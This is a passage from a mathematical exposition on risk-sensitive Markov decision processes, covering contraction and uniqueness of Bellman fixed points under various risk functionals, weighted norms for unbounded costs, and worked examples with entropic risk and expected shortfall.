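Shen and colleagues prove that the fixed point V is also the lowest nested cost that any Markov policy can achieve, including policies that change over time or randomise, provided that the action sets are compact and the costs and evaluations are suitably continuous. As in the risk-neutral case, V ≤ T_π V for every π, so by monotonicity no policy has a nested cost below V. A policy that picks a minimising action in every state attains V. For a randomised policy, Shen and colleagues average the evaluations of the separate actions, so the agent does not treat its own randomisation as a risk.

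The non-expansive property is also useful for other operators. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the transition probabilities as uncertain and applies a risk functional to the output of the ordinary Bellman operator across the possible models. That operator is a contraction for each model, and composing a contraction with a non-expansive functional gives another contraction.

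### Speed of convergence and error bounds

Value iteration from any bounded guess v satisfies

‖Tⁿv − V‖ ≤ βⁿ ‖v − V‖.

For every functional in this class, β is the smallest contraction factor that works for all pairs of functions, because adding a constant k to v changes T v by exactly βk. Greater caution changes the fixed point but not the worst-case speed of convergence.

To bound the error without knowing V, use the triangle inequality:

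‖v − V‖ ≤ ‖v − T v‖ + ‖T v − T V‖ ≤ ‖v − T v‖ + β ‖v − V‖.

Rearranging gives

‖v − V‖ ≤ ‖T v − v‖ / (1 − β).

One application of the operator therefore bounds the error of any guess. If the guess is the exact solution for a different functional or θ, the same formula bounds the difference between the two solutions. For example, the risk-neutral value of state 1 in the two-state chain is 8.18. Applying the entropic operator once with θ = 1 raises it to 8.51 and leaves state 2 at 10, so the error is at most 0.33/0.1 = 3.3. The actual error is 0.39, well below the bound.

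Monotonicity and translation invariance also give a two-sided bound. If T v − v lies between m and M in every state, then

T v + βm/(1 − β) ≤ V ≤ T v + βM/(1 − β).

For the lower bound, applying T to both sides of v + m ≤ T v gives T v + βm ≤ T²v. Each further application adds a term with one more factor of β, and the terms sum to βm/(1 − β). The upper bound works in the same way. In the example, no state's value falls (m = 0), so 8.51 is a lower bound for state 1.

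Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also carries over. If π′ picks the minimising actions against V_π, then T_π′ V_π = T V_π ≤ V_π. Applying T_π′ repeatedly to both sides gives V_π′ ≤ V_π, so the new policy is at least as good in every state. *Beyond Expectation* proves this improvement property for nested entropic risk in finite problems, and proves the contraction property for both signs of the risk parameter. The paper also warns about an easy sign error. Algorithms often store the entropic value multiplied by its risk parameter. If that parameter is negative, the multiplication reverses the ranking of actions, so an algorithm that optimises the stored number in the usual direction picks the worst action.

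### Earlier proofs and coherence

Earlier work often assumed coherence, partly because its proofs used the dual form, which expresses a coherent functional as a worst-case expectation. According to Shen and colleagues, Andrzej Ruszczyński's 2010 proof that value iteration converges took this approach, with all costs discounted to period 0. Their own proof puts the discount factor outside the functional and requires only monotonicity, translation invariance and a value of 0 for a sure cost of 0.

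Kopa and Šmíd (2022), in *Contractivity of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon*, keep the coherence assumption but simplify Ruszczyński's setting. They define the risk functional through its set of distributions and prove that the Bellman operator itself is a contraction, a result that also applies to algorithms other than value iteration. If v and w are costs, let Q be the worst distribution in the set for v. The same set is used to evaluate w, so ρ(w) is at least E_Q[w]. Therefore ρ(v) − ρ(w) is at most E_Q[v − w], which cannot exceed ‖v − w‖.

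Kopa and Šmíd make other assumptions that are stronger than the contraction theorem needs. They use the same set of distributions in every period and state, which rules out, for example, ES at level 0.95 in safe states and 0.99 in dangerous ones. They also assume bounded, non-negative rewards and a functional whose value always lies between the smallest and largest outcomes. Non-negativity helps them show that the infinite nested criterion exists, but the contraction property implies this for bounded rewards of either sign. The condition on the functional's value follows from coherence, so it isn't a separate restriction.

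Coherence is still useful for other purposes. Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, use the dual form to study the effect of small modeling errors. They show that the optimal value changes continuously with the model's parameters if the costs, transition probabilities, available actions and risk functional do too. The dual form is not needed to establish that the value function exists and is unique.

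### The two-state chain with different functionals

In the chain from the first section, state 2 costs 1 per period forever, while state 1 is free and leads to either state with probability one half. With β = 0.9, V(2) = 10 for every functional in the theorem, because there is no uncertainty in state 2. Only the value of state 1 depends on the functional:

V(1) = 0.9 ρ(V(1) or 10, with equal probability).

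For entropic risk with θ = 1 and the discount factor outside, this becomes V(1) = 0.9 log((exp(V(1)) + exp(10))/2), so V(1) is about 8.57. For ES at level 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes is 10, so V(1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Functional | V(1) |
|---|---|
| VaR at level 0.5 | 0 |
| Expectation | 8.18 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1, discount inside | 8.55 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1, discount outside | 8.57 |
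| ES at level 0.5 | 9 |
| Worst case | 9 |

Starting from zero, value iteration takes 66 rounds for each of these functionals before the largest change falls below 0.001. State 2 always converges most slowly, and its error is multiplied by exactly 0.9 each round.

The VaR result shows that a unique fixed point need not be a sensible value. At level 0.5, VaR is the lower of two equally likely outcomes, so the equation is V(1) = 0.9 V(1) and its only solution is 0. This value implies that state 1 is free forever, although the process is certain to leave it eventually. At any level above 0.5, VaR is the higher outcome and V(1) jumps to 9.

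### Two fixed points with mean plus standard deviation

The mean plus k standard deviations is translation invariant but not monotone, so the contraction theorem does not apply to it. With k = 1.5, the chain shows what can go wrong. The standard deviation of two equally likely outcomes is half the distance between them, so the equation for state 1 is

V(1) = 0.9 [ (V(1) + 10)/2 + 0.75 |V(1) − 10| ].

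If V(1) is below 10, the right-hand side simplifies to 11.25 − 0.225 V(1), which gives V(1) = 11.25/1.225 ≈ 9.18. If V(1) is above 10, it simplifies to 1.125 V(1) − 2.25, which gives V(1) = 18. Both solutions check out:

| V(1) | Mean | 1.5 standard deviations | Sum | Sum × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.18 | 9.59 | 0.61 | 10.20 | 9.18 |
| 18 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 18 |

The second solution exists because a high estimate for state 1 increases the spread between the two possible next values, and the penalty on this spread keeps the estimate high. The two solutions are 8.82 apart. Before discounting, the functional evaluates them at 10.20 and 20, which are 9.80 apart, and this increase in distance is enough to cancel the discount factor.

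This is possible because the functional is not monotone. If the two outcomes are 8 and 10, it gives 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, but raising the lower outcome to 9 reduces the result to 9.5 + 0.75 = 10.25. Every translation-invariant functional that is non-expansive must be monotone. Suppose X ≤ Y and the largest gap between them is g. Then X + g/2 differs from Y by at most g/2 in every case, so a non-expansive, translation-invariant functional gives ρ(X) + g/2 ≤ ρ(Y) + g/2, which means ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A translation-invariant functional that is not monotone must therefore increase the distance between some pair of random costs.

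Value iteration from zero converges to 9.18, which is the value of the nested criterion. Even this solution is hard to defend, because it means the agent would accept a certain cost of 9.18 to avoid a random cost that can never exceed 9. The process takes at least one period to reach state 2, so no run starting in state 1 has a total discounted cost above 0.9 × 10 = 9. Value iteration moves away from the other solution, even when it starts nearby. With the estimate for state 2 held at 10, a guess of 17 for state 1 falls to 16.88 and eventually approaches 9.18, while a guess of 19 rises to 19.13 and then grows without limit.

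An operator that is not monotone can still have a unique fixed point. In this chain, raising the lower outcome reduces the evaluation whenever k is above 1, but a second fixed point appears only when k exceeds 11/9 (about 1.22). Stronger discounting can restore uniqueness. Taking the mean plus k standard deviations increases distances by a factor of at most √(1 + k²), so the operator is a contraction if β is below 1/√(1 + k²). For k = 1.5, this guarantees a unique fixed point in every bounded problem with β below 0.55. For the same k, this chain has a second fixed point only when β is above 0.8.

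A better remedy is to penalise only outcomes above the mean:

ρ(X) = E[X] + λ E[ max(X − E[X], 0) ].

Raising an outcome that lies below the mean also raises the mean, which increases the first term but reduces every upward deviation. If the outcome has probability p and rises by a small amount h, the functional changes by hp(1 − λP(X > E[X])). This change cannot be negative if λ is between 0 and 1, and the functional is then monotone. With λ = 1, the chain has a single fixed point with V(1) ≈ 8.71.

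The limit on λ matters because the functional can violate Shen and colleagues' monotonicity axiom when λ is above 1, although they allow λ to be any real number. For example, if λ = 1.5 and a cost is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, the functional gives 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.09 = 1.035. That is more than the 1 it gives for a sure cost of 1, even though the random cost never exceeds 1.

### Operators built from prediction errors

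Some learning algorithms introduce risk sensitivity by transforming prediction errors. Let q(s, a) be the estimated cost of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally. The temporal-difference error is the gap between this estimate and what the next step reveals:

δ = c + β min over a′ of q(s′, a′) − q(s, a).

In 2002, Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed weighting positive and negative errors differently. A cautious agent multiplies the error δ by 1 + κ when costs are higher than expected (δ > 0) and by 1 − κ when they are lower, for some κ between 0 and 1.

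Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that this rule belongs to a larger family, the utility-based shortfall. For a continuous, strictly increasing function u and a constant u₀, the shortfall of X is the number m that solves

E[u(X − m)] = u₀.

Choosing u(x) = x and u₀ = 0 gives the expectation, while u(x) = exp(θx) with θ > 0 and u₀ = 1 gives entropic risk. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule corresponds to a u made of two straight lines that meet at zero. Every shortfall is monotone and translation invariant, so the operator that applies it to c + βv is a β-contraction. If the shortfall of a sure cost of 0 is not 0, that value acts like a constant added to every cost.

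The paper applies this family to an experiment in which 30 people played 80 rounds of three investment decisions. For most participants, the best-fitting u was concave for better-than-expected rewards and convex for worse-than-expected ones, so the resulting functional is generally neither convex nor concave. A theory that required convexity would therefore not cover the behaviour the model was meant to describe.

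Computing a shortfall exactly means solving an equation for m in every state and for every action. The learning version takes a small step towards the solution instead. With step size η, it uses the operator

(H q)(s, a) = q(s, a) + η ( E[u(δ)] − u₀ ).

The fixed points of H satisfy the shortfall equation, E[u(δ)] = u₀, so H has the same solution as the direct operator. E[u(δ)] is an ordinary expectation, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it.

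H usually contracts more slowly. Suppose the slope of u always lies between ε > 0 and L, and η is at most the smaller of 1 and 1/L. If two estimates q and q′ differ by at most d, each transition changes u(δ) by some slope ξ between ε and L times the change in δ. The part of the difference that comes from the old estimate is then at most (1 − ηE[ξ])d, and the part from the next state is at most ηβE[ξ]d. Their sum is largest when E[ξ] = ε, so the contraction factor is

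1 − η(1 − β)ε.

*Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (2023) weights errors by 2τ and 2(1 − τ) and derives the same factor, with the smaller weight in place of ε. The factor is then 1 − 2η(1 − β) min{τ, 1 − τ}.

For Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule, the slopes are 1 − κ and 1 + κ, so the largest permitted step for κ ≥ 0 is 1/(1 + κ). The table shows the guaranteed factors for β = 0.9 and exact expectations:

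| κ | Contraction factor of H | Rounds to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 437 |

The direct operator's factor is 0.9 for every κ, so the slower rate comes from taking small steps, not from the risk functional.

Exponential u has no positive minimum slope over the whole real line, so the argument for H works only on a bounded range of errors. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restricts the estimates to a ball and uses the smallest slope that can occur there. The operator might move estimates out of the ball, so the proof also requires that the operator does not move the centre too far. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the bounds on the true solution to find the range of errors that can occur at that solution, then replaces u with straight lines outside that range. This leaves the solution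 unchanged.

Either way, the guaranteed convergence can be extremely slow. In the two-state chain with θ = 1 and estimates between 0 and 10, errors range from −10 to 9, so the slope of exp(x) ranges from e⁻¹⁰ to e⁹. Even with the largest permitted step, e⁻⁹, the guaranteed contraction factor is about 1 − 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.9 for the direct entropic operator.

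## What must be finite when costs are unbounded?

Queue lengths, stock levels and debts have no natural upper limit, so costs that grow with them are unbounded. The contraction theorem does not cover such problems. If the cost is |x| and x can be any number, the value function has an infinite supremum norm, so it lies outside the space of bounded functions to which the theorem applies.

### Measuring size relative to a weight

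The usual remedy is to measure functions relative to a weight function b with b(s) ≥ 1 in every state. The weighted norm is

‖v‖_b = sup over s of |v(s)| / b(s).

A function has finite weighted norm if its absolute value is at most some constant times the weight function b. With b(x) = |x| + 1, the function 5|x| has norm 5, while x² has infinite norm. The functions with finite weighted norm form a complete space, so Banach's theorem can be used again. Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, credits the approach to Lippman and Wessels, who published it in the 1970s.

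In the risk-neutral case, dividing the Bellman equation by b gives a Bellman equation for v/b in which the discount factor for a move from s to s′ is β b(s′)/b(s). This factor exceeds β whenever the process moves to a state with a larger weight, and it can exceed 1. Whether the operator is a contraction in the weighted norm therefore depends on how fast b grows along the process.

### Bäuerle and Glauner's conditions

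Bäuerle and Glauner use separate weight functions for large costs and large gains. The following version of their conditions uses a single weight function b and is slightly stronger but simpler. Here α is a growth constant, not the level of ES.

- Costs: ρ(|c|) ≤ b(s) for every state and action.
- Growth: ρ(b(s′)) ≤ α b(s) for every state and action.
- Local integrable bound: near each state and action, one random variable with a finite p-th moment bounds both |c| and b(s′).
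- Functional: ρ is coherent and law-invariant and has the Fatou property.
- Discounting: αβ < 1.

The condition on costs limits their risk but not their size, so a one-step cost can, for example, have a normal distribution. The growth condition limits the risk of the weight at the next state. Together with αβ < 1, it ensures that discounting outpaces the growth of the weight. If costs are bounded, b can be constant, which gives α = 1 and reduces αβ < 1 to β < 1.

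The local bound supplies the single bounding variable that the Fatou property requires. Without the local bound, there may be no best action. Suppose an agent can choose any number a from 0 to 1. If a > 0, the agent wins (1 − a)/a with probability a, and if a = 0, it wins nothing. The expected gain is 1 − a for every positive a, so it approaches 1 as a approaches 0, but no action achieves 1. The costs satisfy the first condition with b = 1, since the expected absolute cost never exceeds 1, but the prizes near a = 0 are so large that no random variable with a finite mean bounds them all, so the local bound excludes this case.

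The growth condition applies to b itself, even if b limits large gains, because the contraction argument uses the absolute difference between two guesses. A large disagreement about gains therefore matters as much as one about costs. Bäuerle and Glauner point out that their condition on the weight for gains is stronger than requiring the evaluated gains to grow slowly.

### From subadditivity to a contraction

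A coherent functional satisfies a triangle inequality:

|ρ(X) − ρ(Y)| ≤ ρ(|X − Y|).

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that |ρ(X) − ρ(Y)| ≤ ρ(|X − Y|). Since X = Y + (X − Y), subadditivity gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(X − Y), and by monotonicity the last term is at most ρ(|X − Y|). Swapping X and Y gives the other direction.

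Now take two guesses v and w, and let d = ‖v − w‖_b, so that |v − w| ≤ d·b in every state. For any action,

|ρ(c + βv(s′)) − ρ(c + βw(s′))| ≤ ρ(β|v(s′) − w(s′)|) ≤ ρ(βd·b(s′)) = βd ρ(b(s′)) ≤ αβd·b(s).

The steps use the triangle inequality, monotonicity, positive homogeneity and the growth condition, in that order. Minimising over actions preserves the bound, as it did for bounded costs. Dividing by b(s) and taking the supremum over states gives

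‖T v − T w‖_b ≤ αβ ‖v − w‖_b.

Setting w = 0 in the same inequality shows that T v has finite weighted norm if v does. T therefore has exactly one fixed point V with finite weighted norm, and |V(s)| ≤ b(s)/(1 − αβ). Bäuerle and Glauner state uniqueness among functions between their lower and upper bounds, but the inequality rules out a second fixed point among all functions with finite weighted norm.

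### Why the argument needs coherence

For bounded costs, the two guesses differed by at most a constant, so monotonicity and translation invariance were enough. Here the bound on the difference is d·b(s′), which is random. Separating it from the rest of the cost requires subadditivity, and taking out the factor βd requires positive homogeneity.

Without subadditivity, uniqueness can fail even if all the other conditions hold. Take β = 0.9 and value-at-risk (VaR) at level 0.95, and consider a process on the states 1, 2, 3, … with a free stopping state. From state n, one of three things happens:

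- With probability 0.04, the agent pays (10/9)ⁿ and the process stops.
- With probability 0.04, the process moves to state n + 1 at no cost.
- With probability 0.92, the process stops at no cost.

Let b(n) = (10/9)ⁿ, with b = 1 in the stopping state. A large payment has a probability of only 4 per cent, so the VaR of the one-step cost is 0. Moving to n + 1 has the same probability, so the VaR of b at the next state is 1. The growth condition therefore holds with α = 1, and αβ = 0.9.

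With VaR, v(n) = k(10/9)ⁿ is a fixed point for every k from 0 to 1, and its weighted norm is at most 1. If the process moves on, the discounted future cost is 0.9 v(n + 1) = k(10/9)ⁿ. The two costly outcomes have a combined probability of 8 per cent, which is more than 5 per cent, so VaR equals the smaller of the two costs. This is k(10/9)ⁿ, which equals v(n). With ES at the same level, the conditions hold with α ≈ 1.07, and the only fixed point is the one with k = 1.

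Bäuerle and Glauner show that the risk functional ρ need not be coherent in some models on the real line whose costs are bounded below. Costs must rise with both the current state and the next state, and a higher current state must lead to higher next states. The functional must be positively homogeneous and comonotonic additive, which means that ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) whenever X and Y rise and fall together. VaR has both properties. The fixed point is then unique among increasing functions within the bounds. This result does not cover the example above because the large payment occurs when the process stops, not when it moves up.

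Shen and colleagues keep the weighted norm but do not require the functional to be coherent. Instead, they apply the growth condition to a coherent upper bound on it. To construct the bound, they take the largest increase in risk that X can cause when added to any other cost,

sup over Y of { ρ(X + Y) − ρ(Y) },

and then scale the result to make it positively homogeneous. For a coherent ρ, this bound is ρ itself, so the growth condition is the same as before. For VaR in the example, adding b(s′) to a suitable cost can raise VaR by as much as b(n + 1). This increases α from 1 to 10/9, and αβ is then exactly 1, so the condition fails. For entropic risk, the upper bound is the worst case, so the condition requires b to be bounded over the possible next states.

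### Which moments must be finite

The growth condition makes sense only if ρ(b(s′)) is finite. What this requires depends on the functional. For a non-negative cost X, the requirements are:

| Functional | Sufficient condition for a finite value |
|---|---|
| Expectation | Finite mean |
| ES at any level below 1 | Finite mean |
| Mean plus a multiple of the upper semideviation of order r | Finite r-th moment |
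| Distortion risk measure with g(u) = √u | A finite moment of some order above 2 |
| Entropic value-at-risk | E[exp(tX)] finite for some t > 0 |
| Worst case | X bounded |

ES needs only a finite mean because it multiplies probabilities by at most 1/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is its level. A non-negative cost X therefore has an ES of at most E[X]/(1 − ℓ). The distortion risk measure with g(u) = √u gives the worst outcomes unlimited relative weight, so a finite mean is not enough. Bäuerle and Glauner use Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, to show that, in general, the more sharply the weights rise towards the worst outcomes, the higher the moment that must be finite.

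Entropic value-at-risk at level ℓ is the smallest value of (1/t) log(E[exp(tX)]/(1 − ℓ)) over t > 0. Unlike entropic risk, it is coherent. For a standard normal cost at level 0.95 it is 2.45, not far above the ES of 2.06. But it is finite only if the cost has a finite exponential moment, so it can be infinite for costs whose ES is finite. A coherent functional can therefore still be unsuitable for heavy-tailed costs.

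The requirement applies to b(s′), not to the noise in the model. *Value function approximations for risk-averse linear-quadratic optimal control* (Sopasakis and Vlahakis, 2026) studies linear systems with symmetric noise W and quadratic costs over a finite horizon, and assumes that ρ(‖W‖²) is finite. For ES, the noise must therefore have finite variance. Entropic value-at-risk requires E[exp(t‖W‖²)] to be finite for some t > 0. Normal noise satisfies this, but noise with exponential tails does not, although all its ordinary moments are finite.

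Sopasakis and Vlahakis also prove that the value function equals a quadratic function from the risk-neutral problem plus a remainder that grows at most linearly. A weight of the form ‖x‖² + k is therefore a natural choice for such systems.

### A random walk

Suppose the state moves from x to x + Z, where Z is a random step whose distribution does not depend on x, and the cost is |x|. Choose b(x) = |x| + k. Since |x + Z| ≤ |x| + |Z|,

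ρ(b(x′)) ≤ |x| + k + ρ(|Z|) ≤ (1 + ρ(|Z|)/k) b(x).

The growth condition holds with α = 1 + ρ(|Z|)/k, which we can bring as close to 1 as we like by raising k. So if a coherent functional ρ satisfies the other conditions and ρ(|Z|) is finite, there is a unique fixed point for any β below 1. For β = 0.9, k must exceed 9ρ(|Z|). If the steps are standard normal and ρ is ES at level 0.95, then ρ(|Z|) ≈ 2.34 and any k above about 21 is enough.

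The choice of k does not affect the fixed point, but it does affect what the contraction guarantees. If each step is +1 or −1, then ρ(|Z|) = 1 for every coherent functional. For β = 0.9, the guarantees are:

| k | αβ | Rounds to cut the error tenfold | Error at x = 0 allowed by a weighted error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 230 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 25 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.901 | 23 | 10 |

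A large k guarantees faster convergence, but the weighted norm then says little about errors near the origin.

With equally likely steps of +1 and −1, the value at x = 0 is about 20.6 under the expectation and 90 under ES at level 0.5, where the value function is 10|x| + 90. The ES value is the same as if every step led away from the origin. Even then, distance grows by only 1 per period, so the discounted costs have a finite sum.

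The same method works for quadratic costs. Shen and colleagues consider a state that shrinks by some factor each period before standard normal noise is added. Their risk measure ρ is the mean plus λ < 1 times the upper semideviation of order 2. They show that ρ(x′²) ≤ γx² + K for constants γ < 1 and K, and use the weight 1 + κx² with κ > 0. A small κ brings α close to 1, as a large k does in the random walk. The weight is quadratic and the semideviation squares it again, so the calculation uses the fourth moment of the noise.

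### Multiplicative growth

Raising k does not help if the state grows in proportion to its size. Suppose x is positive, the cost is x, and the next state is xG, where G is 1.2 or 0.9 with equal probability. Positive homogeneity suggests trying V(x) = mx. The Bellman equation becomes m = 1 + βρ(G)m, so

V(x) = x / (1 − βρ(G)), provided βρ(G) < 1.

With b(x) = x + 1, the growth condition holds with α = ρ(G), because ρ(G) is at least 1 for the functionals considered here. Adding a constant to the weight cannot reduce α further, because the constant is negligible for large x.

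| Functional | ρ(G) | β must be below | V at β = 0.8 | V at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1.05 | 0.952 | 6.25x | 18.2x |
| ES at level 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.909 | 8.33x | 100x |
| ES at level 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.833 | 25x | infinite |

Caution changes only the fixed point when costs are bounded, but when they are unbounded it also changes the range of discount factors that guarantee one. At β = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent has a finite value function, but an agent using expected shortfall (ES) at level 0.5 does not. Under this ES, the state grows by 20 per cent every period, so discounted costs grow by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 each period, without limit.

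The formula can mislead if the condition fails. At β = 0.99, βρ(G) ≈ 1.04 under the expectation, and the formula returns about −25.3x. This solves the risk-neutral Bellman equation and has finite weighted norm, but every cost is positive and the true expected total is infinite. A solver that looks only for a linear solution would report a finite negative number.

### When the growth condition is too strict

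The growth condition must hold in every state, even those from which growth is unusually fast. Toda, who studies the risk-neutral case, calls it very strong for this reason, and gives the example of an economy that switches between expansions and recessions. Suppose the two alternate, and x grows by 30 per cent in an expansion and shrinks by 20 per cent in a recession. With a weight proportional to x and β = 0.9, an expansion gives αβ = 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, which exceeds 1. But the combined factor over two periods is 0.9² × 1.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.84, so discounting more than offsets the growth.

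Toda replaces the limit on the fastest growth with a limit on average growth, and proves uniqueness for an expected-utility model with finitely many regimes. In the alternating example, it is enough to make the weight about 27.5 per cent larger in expansions than in recessions for the same x, which reduces the factor to 0.92 in both regimes.

The condition must also hold for every action. If an agent in the multiplicative model could also choose to double x, α would be at least 2 and the condition would fail at β = 0.9, even though no cost-minimising agent would do so. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024) notes that the literature on existence typically imposes a stability condition of this kind under all policies. Removing clearly inferior actions before checking the condition can therefore change whether it holds.

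In some problems, the growth condition holds automatically. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, consider a controller that learns an unknown vector of parameters while it acts. Their weight is 1 plus the expected squared length of this vector, given current information. New information changes this expectation, but the average change is zero whatever the controller does. For the ordinary expectation, α is therefore 1, and any discount factor below 1 gives a unique solution with finite weighted norm. Under ES, α is generally larger, because ES exceeds the mean of any cost that is not certain. The general bound for ES at level 0.5 gives α ≤ 2, which guarantees uniqueness only for β below 0.5.

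Wang and colleagues also relax the condition on costs. They allow unbounded controls, so some policies have costs that grow faster than the weight, and the operators for those policies can map a function with finite weighted norm to one with infinite norm. The operator for the best policy still keeps the norm finite, because costs are non-negative and at least one policy has costs that grow no faster than the weight.

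*Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Stochastic Bellman Equation* (2019) uses a family of seminorms instead of a single weight. Each seminorm measures a function on only part of the state space, taking the largest value over a bounded region of the variable the agent controls and an average over the random shocks. The paper proves uniqueness for problems in which both rewards and shocks are unbounded, but describes rewards that are unbounded below as a remaining challenge.

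### Other solutions outside the growth class

Even if all the conditions hold, the fixed point is unique only among functions with finite weighted norm. Take the multiplicative model again, with the ordinary expectation and β = 0.9. The value function is about 18.2x. Adding kxᵖ gives another solution if

0.9 E[Gᵖ] = 1, or equivalently (1.2ᵖ + 0.9ᵖ)/2 = 1/0.9.

This holds for p ≈ 1.84, so 18.2x + kx^1.84 solves the Bellman equation for every number k. The growth bound excludes these functions unless k = 0, because x^1.84/(x + 1) increases without limit. The negative solution, p ≈ −6.04, gives functions that become infinite as x approaches 0, where b stays close to 1, so the same bound excludes them.

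As with bounded costs, a solution v equals the expected total cost if the term βⁿE[v(xₙ)] vanishes as n grows. If v grows at most linearly, this term shrinks in proportion to 0.945ⁿ. For x^1.84, the growth of the state exactly offsets discounting, so the term equals x^1.84 for every n. Such a solution includes a future cost that the agent never incurs.

A faster-growing weight establishes uniqueness in a larger class of functions, up to a limit. When b(x) = x^q + 1 with q between 1 and 1.84, α = E[G^q]. At q = 1.5, αβ is about 0.976, so the contraction is slower than with the linear weight but rules out other solutions in a larger class. At q ≈ 1.84, αβ reaches 1, and the other solutions appear at exactly this exponent.

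The class is smaller under ES than under the expectation. ES at level 0.5 always evaluates an increasing function of x at 1.2x, so at β = 0.8 the power must satisfy 0.8 × 1.2ᵖ = 1. This gives p ≈ 1.22, compared with about 3.18 for the expectation. The functions 25x + kx^1.22 solve the ES equation for every k ≥ 0, so a numerical method that lets its estimates grow only slightly faster than linearly could converge to one with k > 0.

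In the risk-neutral case with non-negative costs, the optimal cost is the smallest non-negative solution of the Bellman equation, which gives another way to identify the right solution. Bertsekas (2017) uses this classical result in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* for undiscounted problems with a cost-free terminal state. It also covers discounted problems, since a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance of stopping in each period. In the multiplicative model, a positive k gives a larger solution than 18.2x, and a negative k gives one that is negative for large x. Value iteration converges to 18.2x from zero but to 18.2x + x^1.84 from x^1.84, so the starting guess must also satisfy the growth bound.

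## Why can entropic risk give no fixed point, or two, despite discounting?

For a coherent functional, a unique fixed point exists as long as discounting outpaces the growth of the weight function and the technical conditions hold. These conditions are not enough for entropic risk, which is not coherent. A problem with a discount factor below 1 and a unique risk-neutral value function can have no entropic fixed point, or two that grow at the same rate. The cause is the exponential in (1/θ) log E[exp(θv(s′))], where θ is positive unless stated otherwise.

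### Exponential moments

The entropic operator gives a finite value only if E[exp(θv(s′))] is finite. Whether it is depends on how fast v grows, how heavy the tails of the next state are, and how large θ is:

| Distribution of the next state | v grows linearly | v grows quadratically |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | finite for every θ | finite for every θ |
| Normal | finite for every θ | finite for small θ only |
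| Poisson | finite for every θ | infinite for every θ |
| Exponential tails | finite for small θ only | infinite for every θ |
| Lognormal | infinite for every θ | infinite for every θ |

The ordinary expectation of v is finite in every cell. Entropic risk requires a finite exponential moment at exponent t = θ, while entropic value-at-risk requires one only for some t > 0.

In *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones*, Al Ahdab and Leth (2026) describe the set of linear functions at which the operator is finite. The set contains every linear function they consider when the noise is Poisson, but inverse-Gaussian noise has exponential tails and restricts the set to functions whose slope is below a limit that shrinks as θ grows. If the set contains a function, it also contains every smaller non-negative one, but it may not contain twice that function. When θ < 0 and costs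 are non-negative, exp(θv) never exceeds 1, so its expectation is always finite.

### Why the weighted-norm argument fails

The contraction proof for unbounded costs bounded the difference between two guesses by d·b(s′), where b is the weight function, and then took the factor d out of the functional. Entropic risk does not allow this, because

ρ_θ(dX) = d ρ_dθ(X).

Entropic risk therefore penalises large values more than proportionally. Suppose x′ is standard normal and θ = 0.5. The function x′²/2 has an expectation of 0.5 and an entropic risk of 0.69. Doubling the function raises its expectation only to 1 but makes its entropic risk infinite.

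To get a contraction from the earlier argument, we would need ρ_θ(d·b(s′)) ≤ αd·b(s) for every d, with αβ < 1. The left side equals d·ρ_dθ(b(s′)), and as d grows, ρ_dθ(b(s′)) approaches the highest possible value of b(s′). This explains the worst-case condition of Shen and colleagues, which normal noise can't satisfy if b is unbounded. The condition is only sufficient, so violating it does not prove that uniqueness fails, but an example with explicit solutions shows that uniqueness can fail.

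### A linear system with quadratic costs

Consider a system without control whose state moves from x to x′ = ax + w, where w is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The cost per period is qx²/2, with q > 0. We look for a solution of the form v(x) = px²/2 + k.

Given x, the next state is normal with mean ax. If θσ²p < 1, completing the square in the exponent gives

E[exp(θpx′²/2)] = (1 − θσ²p)^(−1/2) · exp( θpa²x² / (2(1 − θσ²p)) ).

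If θσ²p ≥ 1, the exponential grows at least as fast as the normal density falls, and the expectation is infinite. Taking logarithms, dividing by θ, multiplying by β and adding the cost gives a new quadratic function. Matching the coefficients of x² in the Bellman equation gives

p = q + βa²p / (1 − θσ²p), valid for θσ²p < 1.

The constant is then k = −β log(1 − θσ²p) / (2θ(1 − β)). In the risk-neutral case the equation for p is linear, and its only solution is p = q/(1 − βa²). For θ > 0 it is quadratic:

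θσ²p² − (1 + θσ²q − βa²)p + q = 0.

Take q = 1, βa² = 0.45 and θσ² = 0.05. The equation simplifies to p² − 12p + 20 = 0, so p = 2 or p = 10. Both satisfy θσ²p < 1. With β = 0.9 and σ² = 1, the two fixed points are x² + 9.5 and 5x² + 62.4, compared with 0.91x² + 8.2 for a risk-neutral agent. Both fixed points are quadratic, so a growth bound can't exclude just one of them. In the previous section, a weighted norm could exclude the extra solutions because they grew faster than the true value function.

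For βa² < 1, valid solutions exist only if

θσ²q ≤ (1 − √(βa²))².

When βa² = 0.45 and q = 1, the limit on θσ² is about 0.108. The quadratic also has real roots when θσ²q is very large, but those roots violate θσ²p < 1.

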